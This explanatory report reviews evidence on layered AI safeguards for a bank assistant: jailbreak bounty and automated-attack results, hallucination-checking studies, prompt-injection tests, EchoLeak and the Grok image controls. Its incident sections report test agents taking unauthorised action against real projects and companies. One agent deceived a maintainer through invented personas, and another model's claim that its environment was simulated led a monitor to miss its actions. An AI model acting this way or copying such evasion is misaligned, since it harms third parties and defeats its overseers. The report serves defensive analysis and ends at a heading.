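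Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. About 183 people actively tried to find one, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so the test showed that strong protection was possible but not that it was practical.

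A replay of some of the participants' prompts gives a rough idea of what each layer contributed:

| Layers in place | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three-quarters of what was left. However, Sharma and colleagues, like Ramakrishnan and Balaji, added the layers in only one order, so how well the output classifier works alone is unknown. The starting figure was probably low because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the harmful content was often lost.

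A later version was much more practical, increasing refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test, it blocked 95 per cent of attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers (2025), 339 people took part, for about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

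Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts. These points are fair for weapons but apply less to the bank, because someone trying to obtain a wrongful refund knows at once whether the money has arrived.

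Cunningham and colleagues tested the successors in the same way. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
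| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, followed by a probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cost fell sharply and refusal rates were low throughout, but the improvement in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. The final system had one in 198,000 attempts. At the cascade's rate, that many attempts would find between one and two, so the result doesn't show that the final system is safer. Together, the three newer systems do look better than the original, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against 13 in 695,000, but Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

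If the gain is real, it began with removing a layer. Replacing two classifiers that each checked half of the exchange with one that checked all of it roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities. Giving an existing check the whole conversation may therefore help the bank more than adding another.

The final system's second stage averages the scores of a probe and a separate classifier. To find out which detectors complement each other, Cunningham and colleagues compared their scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and the classifier therefore made more independent errors, and combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. This agrees with the theory that layers should work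 by different methods.

The finding comes from a fixed set of exchanges, though, and the people who wrote them were not trying to get past this probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack did target their probes, and neither probe blocked any of the adapted prompts on Vicuna. Their probes were simpler than this one, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the independence found on old attacks may not hold on new ones.

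### Outside tests of commercial safeguards

A developer's own tests can miss vulnerabilities that outsiders find. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in their reward programme found no universal jailbreak that drew answers from the two-stage cascade nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study in which staged attacks defeated a layered pipeline.

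Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined. In some areas, they now take much longer to find. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from roughly ten minutes to seven hours by Davies's account. Davies adds that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful content can still take only ten minutes to find. A supplier's strongest protection may therefore cover none of the bank's own risks.

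In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested it with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three Claude models that Anthropic had protected with Constitutional Classifiers. The latest classifier let through 92 to 100 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model, and the jailbroken models lost less than 5 per cent of their capability. Human attackers had earlier spent 1,736 hours on the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe and found one serious vulnerability. The classifiers may have changed between the two tests, and 25 prompts is a small sample, but the results suggest that hours of human effort are a poor measure of resistance to a well-resourced attacker with automated tools.

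When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

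Whether six hours of expert work is enough protection depends on what the attacker gains. Six hours would be too much work for a single £25 refund, but not if the same method works for thousands of refunds. The bank's loss then depends on its daily cap rather than on how long the filters took to break.

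## Experiments on factual errors

Most of the bank's wrong answers will probably come from ordinary questions rather than attacks. Researchers have tested how far retrieval, claim checks and corrections reduce such errors. Their reported error rates depend heavily on whether they count claims or whole answers. If each answer contains ten claims, and each claim has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, about 18 per cent of answers contain an error.

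### Retrieval in legal research tools

In 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said retrieval had cut hallucinations (false or invented content) "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims with more than 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source in support. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 per cent of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 per cent. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated on 43 per cent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

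Part of that improvement came from the tools answering fewer questions. Westlaw's tool gave incomplete answers to 25 per cent of questions, and Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, to 62 per cent. Only about half of Ask Practical Law AI's remaining answers were accurate. Magesh and colleagues found that when these two tools answered, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did better, with 65 per cent of its answers accurate and 18 per cent incomplete. The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products may also have differed from GPT-4 in their models and instructions.

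A newer test found little difference in accuracy between specialised and general tools. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 legal questions to three legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025. The legal products were 78 to 81 per cent accurate and ChatGPT 80 per cent, although the legal products cited better sources. ChatGPT searched the web by default, so all four had some form of retrieval. Each product failed to respond, or could not find the right documents, on 2 to 11 questions. The test doesn't show whether the tools in the earlier study have improved, because the market leaders are missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication.

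A randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX summarises, comes closer to isolating the effect of retrieval. It gave legal tasks to 127 law students. Those with a retrieval-based tool made about as many hallucinated statements as those with no AI, while those with OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no retrieval, made more. But the two AI groups used different models, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

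In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems from two search methods and four models. They asked 149 questions in English about the EU's data protection regulation and 168 in French about a national civil code. The best system, GPT-5 with keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 20.1 per cent of its English answers and 8.3 per cent of its French ones. The worst, which used a small Llama model, did so in nearly half. The study included no baseline without retrieval.

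Neither search method was better for every model. On the French questions, replacing keyword search with search by meaning cut the share of faulty answers from 41.1 to 13.7 per cent for the model Mixtral, but raised it from 8.3 to 22.0 per cent for GPT-5. The bank would therefore have to test its search and its model together.

The exact rates are uncertain. Das and colleagues also report a stricter count that includes only claims the evidence contradicts, so it should never exceed the broader count. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the French questions, the stricter count is 16.6 per cent, twice the broader count. The two counts may rely on different reference texts.

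They also found high error rates on questions with a false premise, such as a customer asking when the bank will refund a fee it never charged. But in the Stanford-led study by Magesh and colleagues, the tools were most accurate on such questions.

### How much the retrieved evidence helps

Retrieval can help only if it finds something relevant. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions. Mean accuracy was 67 per cent without retrieval, 69 per cent with a single search, and 75 per cent when a program researched each possible answer separately and wrote a report for the model to read.

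A radiologist judged the retrieved evidence relevant, with nothing incorrect or off-topic, for only 48 of the 104 questions. On those 48, the multi-step method raised accuracy from 68 to 81 per cent. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the other 56 rose only from about 66 to 70 per cent.

The method also turned right answers into wrong ones. On average, models corrected 14.3 per cent of all answers, but accuracy rose by only about 7.5 points, so nearly 7 per cent of answers must have gone from right to wrong. Results varied by model, with GPT-5 gaining seven right answers and losing none, while DeepSeek-R1 gained six and lost eight. Small and mid-sized models generally benefited most, probably because the largest ones already had much of the information the search found.

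Supplying the source text directly avoids failed searches but helps only with what that text covers. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), OpenAI's o3 got 34.7 per cent of its references to laws and precedents wrong when it had neither the legal text nor worked examples. Adding examples lowered this to 30.8 per cent, and supplying the law as well lowered the rate further for every model tested. Overall, the models got 14.8 per cent of references to statutes wrong and 66.9 per cent of references to precedents. A system that retrieves only statutes would therefore provide no source text for precedents, where errors were more common.

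### Adding claim checks and corrections

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, measured the effect of adding claim checks and corrections to retrieval. Their system answers questions from companies' financial filings. It splits each answer into claims, checks each against the filing, and rewrites those that the filing contradicts or doesn't support. For ratios such as a profit margin, it takes the figures from the filing's tables and repeats the calculation. The results on FinQA, a collection of 8,281 questions about earnings reports, were:

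| System | False or unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original retrieval | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with retrieval designed for financial text and tables | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| Full system, with failed claims deleted | 3.6% | 70.2% |
| Full system, with failed claims rewritten | 3.6% | 75.1% |

The paper's headline reduction of 78 per cent is an average over three collections and includes the gain from better retrieval. With retrieval held constant, checking and rewriting reduced the share of faulty claims on FinQA by 68 per cent, from 11.3 to 3.6 per cent. The share was twice as high, at 7.2 per cent, when every kind of claim was checked in the same way.

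However, the share of correct answers hardly changed. One likely reason is that an answer can match the filing in every claim and still use the wrong year's figures. Deleting the failed claims instead of rewriting them lowered accuracy by about five points, because some answers lost information they needed. Rewriting also introduced new errors in 4.1 per cent of a sample of 300 rewritten claims.

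Medical studies have examined the corrections more closely. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, started with GPT-4o answering from cancer guidelines. They then had the same model check and rewrite each fact, and people with medical training compared the answers before and after:

| Questions | Number | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
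|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the method | 50 | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, new questions | 60 | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 40 | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% |

The check did more good than harm in every set. The gain was largest on the tumour board cases, but their evaluation was the weakest. One supervised scientist rated those answers, while four doctors who couldn't see each other's ratings assessed the answers to the new cancer questions. On the tumour board cases, the correction step also introduced errors into 17 per cent of the correct facts that the checker had wrongly flagged.

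The abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 80 per cent, but the detailed results don't support this as a general figure. The closest result is on the 50 questions used to develop the method, where the checker caught 78 per cent of false facts of all kinds. On the other three sets, it caught between 46 and 52 per cent. It caught 38 per cent of outright hallucinations in the new cancer questions and 25 per cent in the tumour board cases. These last two percentages are imprecise because hallucinations made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the facts.

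### Why an order-of-magnitude reduction was much smaller

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited every claim that their checker rejected. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims up to three times. The experiment tested four ways of searching the guidelines, with three runs of each, and produced 1,920 final answers.

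The checker rejected 606 claims, but only 284 of them were wrong. Of the rest, 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. An evaluation that counted every rejection as an error would therefore have reported about twice as many errors as these claims contained.

Wrong rejections made some correct claims worse. After grouping repeated claims, Masimov and colleagues found 75 distinct claims that the checker had rejected although they agreed with the guidelines. The rewriting made 15 of these wrong and weakened another 17. It fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct errors. The final answers still contained 49 genuine errors that the checker rejected, including 17 that corrections had introduced.

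The paper concludes that checking and correction reduced hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 to 32, but the first figure counts claims and the second counts answers. Counted in claims, the reduction was from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

Even that covers only errors the checker had noticed. A doctor reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. If the corrections left those claims unchanged, the totals were roughly:

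| Wrong claims | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the checker | 284 | 49 |
| Accepted by the checker (estimate) | 452 | 452 |
| Total | 736 | 501 |

The total fell by about a third, not nine tenths. The estimate of 452 is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 95 to 963, so the reduction could be between about 19 and 62 per cent. It could also be smaller, because the 49 don't include new errors that the checker accepted. The system was still useful, but its main limitation was the errors that the checker did not detect.

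None of the three studies of claim checking reports how many questions its system declined to answer, and the cardiology model was instructed not to hedge. For the bank, "I don't know, please call us" may be better than a rewritten guess, so the bank's own test should count such replies separately.

### Why these layers share errors

A checker can approve a false answer if it relies on the same faulty source as the assistant. Magesh and colleagues describe a case in which Lexis+ AI applied the legal test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion case that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A checker that compared the answer with the text of *Casey* would have found it well supported. Guo and colleagues warn that a claim marked "supported" agrees with the retrieved source, which may itself be wrong. If the bank changes a fee in October but leaves the old web page in its search index,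 the assistant and its checker can both rely on the old figure.

Vladika and colleagues found that a fresh search for each claim caught more false facts, with fewer false alarms, than reusing the passages used for the original answer. But a fresh search of the same collection can't reveal that the collection is out of date.

Models can also share errors of judgement. When Masimov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a second checker on the same passages, it agreed with 82 per cent of the first checker's correct rejections, but also with 48 per cent of those that contradicted the guidelines. Requiring both checkers to reject a claim would have raised the share of rejections that were justified from 47 to 61 per cent, but would have missed 50 of the 284 genuine errors. The second checker was more useful for deciding what a person should review. Among claims the first checker had accepted, the doctor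 found errors in 3 of the 11 that the second disputed, compared with 2 of the other 89.

Asking the same checker repeatedly is less promising. Vladika and colleagues combined several verdicts from the same model and prompt, but the overall improvement was not significant and the combination caught fewer false facts. Masimov and colleagues found that three runs together caught 71 to 80 per cent of the known errors, compared with 36 to 41 per cent for one run. However, each run appears to have started with a new answer, so some errors counted as missed may not have been in that run's answer.

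### Self-correction compared with an outside source

A model that reviews its own answer without new information has to find any mistakes using the same knowledge that produced them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models tested often failed to correct an error in their own output, even though they corrected the same error when it came from somebody else. Words such as "But" or "However" made a correction more likely, which suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

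*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. The stronger models made fewer errors, but the errors they did make were harder for them to correct.

*VeriSim* (2026) compared two checks on a model that plays a patient so that developers can test medical AI. The simulated patient must not invent symptoms that don't fit the case. The internal check relied only on a prompt, while the external check also looked up medical terms in an outside database. The hallucination rate was 24.2 per cent without a check, 17.8 per cent with the internal check and 6.7 per cent with the external one. The internal check still allowed symptoms that sounded plausible but didn't belong to the patient's condition. The external check made the conversations slightly less realistic.

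A broader benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), found that self-correction and external correction both improved results on average, but external correction did so more consistently. Self-correction can therefore help, particularly with reasoning problems where a second look can reveal a mistake. It is a poor way to check a bank's fee, because the model can't find out what the bank charges by rereading the question.

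For fees, the bank could have a program compare the amount in the draft with the current amount in its billing system. This check would catch an error that came from the outdated web page, because the program uses a different source from the assistant. It would miss an error in the billing system itself, and it would work only if the program could identify which account the customer means.

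## Records from systems in use

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Developers' figures for finished products and reports of real incidents come closer to the conditions a bank's assistant would face, but they seldom show which layer was responsible for the result.

### The same product with its safeguards on and off

Anthropic tests its agents against prompt injection with and without added safeguards, and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Another, auto mode, combines these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. The Opus 4.8 row comes from an earlier card.

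| Task and safeguard | Model | Attempts that succeeded without it | With it | Scenarios broken at least once without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use, probes | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
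| Browser, auto mode | Fable 5.1 | 2.6% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

In the coding test, the probes reduced successful attacks by about four-fifths on Opus 5 but by only a fifth on Sonnet 5. A bank therefore can't assume that a filter will work as well with its own model as it did with another.

The probes also helped much less against a persistent attacker. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 coding scenarios on Fable 5.1. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a computer-use test, the attacker broke 78.6 per cent of scenarios within 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The later cards use 14 computer-use scenarios, and the percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the safeguards probably protected only three more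 scenarios.

The security company Gray Swan built the automated attacker for the coding and computer-use tests. The browser test was Anthropic's own, and its attacks were first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Nobody in that test searched for attacks that could get past auto mode on Fable 5.1. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7 per cent.

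In the earlier card, Anthropic writes that auto mode's two layers "fail independently", because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. The browser test can't confirm this because it only compared having both layers with having neither. It also exaggerates what a customer gains by turning on auto mode, because the product tested, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes, so no customer has the version without safeguards. The tables don't count the legitimate actions that the safeguards blocked, although Anthropic has published refusal rates for its weapons classifiers.

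### A safeguard that weakened another defence

When Anthropic's classifier for hacking requests flags a task, the product can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test, this happened to about 64 per cent of Fable 5.1's requests. Without the probes, no attack worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the figures imply that about 89 per cent of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded. The control against misuse for hacking had therefore exposed users to these attacks.

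The classifier determined which requests went to the older model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. It passed on attacks that looked like hacking, and these may also have been the stronger ones. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, the fallback made no measurable difference.

However, comparing the two cards supports Anthropic's explanation. An older version of the coding attacker succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 without the fallback and 2.68 per cent with it. Sonnet 5 never used the fallback in that test, and the attacker's success rate against it stayed at about 0.3 per cent. If the bank's assistant switches to another model when a filter objects or a server is busy, the bank should test that route separately.

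### EchoLeak and the Grok image tool

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work documents and messages. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an outsider could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. The data came from services connected to the user's own account, so limiting Copilot to that account would not have prevented the leak. Copilot did not stop outside text from acting as an instruction, and it could send data out.

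In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) notes that researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. He had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He argues that the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, also fixed by Microsoft, that had the same three ingredients but, unlike the first, required the user to click a link. The two flaws suggest that the first repair closed one route but left the risky combination in place, though two cases are too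 few to estimate a failure rate.

The controls on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were looser from the start. Mexico Business News' *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown* describes a policy of minimal moderation and a "spicy mode" with fewer restrictions on adult content. Users had Grok edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. After an international backlash, the company introduced three restrictions in January 2026:

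- It blocked the Grok account on the social network X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.
- It blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.
- It limited image creation and editing through the account to paying subscribers.

Of these restrictions, only the editing block applied everywhere and acted on the content of a request. The location block depended on local law, and the subscription rule made users easier to identify without removing the capability. The Washington Times (2026) mentioned reports that the editing block was not yet working, and TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) notes that the company had already restricted image generation and editing the week before. Because the restrictions came so close together,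 a fall in abusive images would not show which one had worked.

### Two sets of incidents during security testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*, published in July 2026, gives a much fuller record. It covers an evaluation rather than ordinary use, but the agents acted on the real internet. Seven models attempted hacking exercises in 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project, then posed as several invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it.

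AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It did have general security monitoring and a sandbox, which isolated the agents from its other systems. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, so the incident is poor evidence of the sandbox's strength. The monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. The project's maintainer, who was not part of AISI's safeguards, had to catch the malicious code.

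AISI is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each exercise has a legitimate solution. Its report is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 went wrong, as did one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

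Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents a few days earlier. Its models were attempting hacking exercises without cyber safeguards, and an outside partner's configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models gained access to real companies' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

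Within about a month, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen and moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to verify that their sandboxes are sealed, state the limits of each exercise in the prompt, confirm that the exercise is solvable, and monitor every run.

### Replaying incidents through each safeguard

Anthropic (2026) later ran the stored records of those three incidents through safeguards that had not been active at the time. One was auto mode's classifier. Another was an offline monitor, which reviews an agent's records after the event:

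| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed the incident, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, probably only because the model had described the harm |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack |

Auto mode would mostly have failed in one incident and the monitor in another, but at least one of them would probably have caught each of the three incidents. Three cases are too few to estimate how often both layers would miss the same incident, but they are direct evidence that the two can miss different things.

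The replay also showed that the monitor failed because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions instead of 1 per cent. A bank whose judge is given the assistant's explanation for a refund should therefore also test the judge without that explanation.

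Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents. But they reacted to the exercises' own instructions, so they would have stopped legitimate tests too. A replay can't fully show what happens after a block, because the model may try something else. Anthropic continued a few runs past the block and found that Mythos 5 often attempted similar actions, which auto mode blocked again.

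### Why incident reports do not give failure rates

Operators rarely publish the failures that their controls stop, so incident reports overrepresent cases in which at least one layer failed and somebody noticed. These reports also mix actual harm with demonstrations. For example, SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak outside research.

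The number of incidents found also depends on how thoroughly the operator searches. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set of runs with internet access that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. Most companies are unlikely to search on that scale.

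Calculating a miss rate requires the total number of faults as well as the number of incidents. Eight wrong answers reaching the bank's customers in a month would mean its layers missed 4 per cent of 200 faults, but only 0.4 per cent of 2,000. If the count drops from eight to four after the bank changes its prompt, filter and model together, the bank can't tell which change helped. The drop could also be chance, since a split of the 12 incidents at least that favourable would occur about 19 per cent of the time even if the changes had no effect.

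### What a deployer should log

To estimate what each layer contributes, the bank needs a record of every request, including those that caused no trouble:

- each layer's verdict, score and threshold
- the text that each layer received, before and after any masking
- the version of every filter, prompt and model, including any fallback model that answered
- any timeout or crash, and whether the system then failed open or closed
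- the final outcome, such as a reviewer's decision, a complaint or a reversed refund

Later layers should also check requests that an earlier layer has stopped, without affecting what the customer receives. Otherwise the bank can't tell whether a later layer would have caught the same fault. With results from every layer and reviewed outcomes, it can count the faults that only one layer caught and the acceptable replies that only that layer stopped.

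Verdicts alone can't reveal the faults that every layer missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and the bank could try the same with two detectors. Suppose each catches 160 of 200 faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.43. About 142 faults appear in both sets, so the method estimates a total of 160 × 160 / 142, or about 180. The detectors caught 178 between them, so it would seem that only two faults got past both, when the true number is 22. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the detectors fail independently, and the bank needs to find out whether they do.

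People therefore have to review some replies that no layer flagged. In this example there are about 97,800 such replies, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain no faults about 80 per cent of the time. The bank can review risky replies more often, such as those that quote a fee or score just below a threshold, and weight the results. If it reviews one in ten replies of a certain kind, each fault it finds there counts as about ten. It can also feed known faults through the live system with payments disabled. These tests confirm that the layers are running, but they cover only the faults the bank has thought of.

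For minor faults, the bank could choose 5 per cent of conversations at random, have one layer record its verdicts in them without blocking anything, and compare the outcomes with the rest. This separates the layer's effect from other changes made at the same time. Turning off blocking would be too risky for refunds and personal data, where replaying stored cases is safer.

Such logs would contain the card numbers and addresses that the bank masks before the model reads a message. The bank should therefore restrict who can read the logs, keep the unmasked text only for cases under review, and delete it on a fixed schedule.

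## Design changes compared with warnings and human review

Most tests of AI safeguards compare one technical control with another, such as a filter with a judge, so they don't show whether changing the design prevents more harm than warning people or asking them to check the results. The best evidence on that comes from workplaces and hospitals, which have used the hierarchy of risk control the longest.

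### Injuries at work

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of attempts to reduce accidents. They reported many results as odds ratios, here the odds of an injury with the measure divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a lower one means fewer injuries:

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
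|---|---|---|
| Engineering changes | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.75 |
| Engineering changes that work without any decision by the worker | 0.31 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
| Group discussions and counselling, short term | 0.67 | 0.38 to 1.21 |
| Inspections and enforcement, short term | 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| Teaching | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.46 |

Engineering changes had by far the largest effect, while the results for teaching are compatible with no effect. This supports ranking technical measures above information, but not design above safeguards. The review's "engineering" category includes both design changes, such as replacing chainsaws with tree-cutting machines, and safeguards, such as machine guards. The bank therefore can't conclude from these figures that leaving out the refund function is better than checking each refund.

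Measures that people could bypass generally did worse. In one healthcare study, needlestick injuries fell by 51 per cent after managers trained staff, introduced safety needles and removed the old ones. They fell by only 22 per cent at a Texas hospital that left the old devices available. However, the studies that tracked injuries over time don't show a clear advantage for automatic protection. Their pooled ratio was 0.58 for automatic devices and 0.55 for those that someone has to activate, although the second figure is much less certain.

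The comparison with teaching is also somewhat unfair. An engineering change usually targets one hazard, whereas much of the teaching tried to reduce injuries of every kind. Two of the studies tested both approaches on the same hazard:

- **Needles in hospitals:** The ratio was 0.72 for safety needles and 0.45 for a one-hour group discussion.
- **Knives for opening boxes:** The ratio was 0.51 for a safer knife and 0.91 for training.

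None of these four results was statistically significant, and the effects in the two studies were in opposite directions. The direct comparisons are therefore too small to show which approach works better.

A design change can also greatly reduce the risk it targets but have little effect on overall risk. Safer disposal containers cut the odds of an injury from a container by 82 per cent, but the odds of any injury from a sharp object fell by only 15 per cent. Similarly, leaving out the refund function would prevent every wrongful refund by the assistant but would not correct any wrong fees.

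### How much of the order is convention

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) point out in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* that the hierarchy ranks measures by their "presumed" effectiveness. They used the five levels published by NIOSH to classify 42 measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned. Thirty-five were administrative controls, such as training and clearer responsibilities, which the hierarchy classes as weak. Six were engineering controls and one was a substitution.

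Either the hospitals chose poor measures or the hierarchy gives too low a rank to measures that suit hospitals. Liberati and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their study can't show which is correct because it classified plans without measuring harm.

Other research often assumes the ranking is correct. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* notes that national institutes in four countries recommend the hierarchy, although it has attracted little scientific interest. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* uses the hierarchy to grade the recommendations in reports on patient-safety incidents. These grades don't measure whether a recommendation prevented another incident.

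*Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain* compared the effects of different ways to protect workers from heat. Changes to the environment were the most effective, as the hierarchy predicts. Clothing came second, although it counts as personal protective equipment, which the hierarchy puts last. Many of the most effective measures were also too expensive to use. So there is reasonable support for preferring technical measures to teaching alone, but the hierarchy's finer ranking is mostly convention.

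### Warnings, confidence ratings and source links

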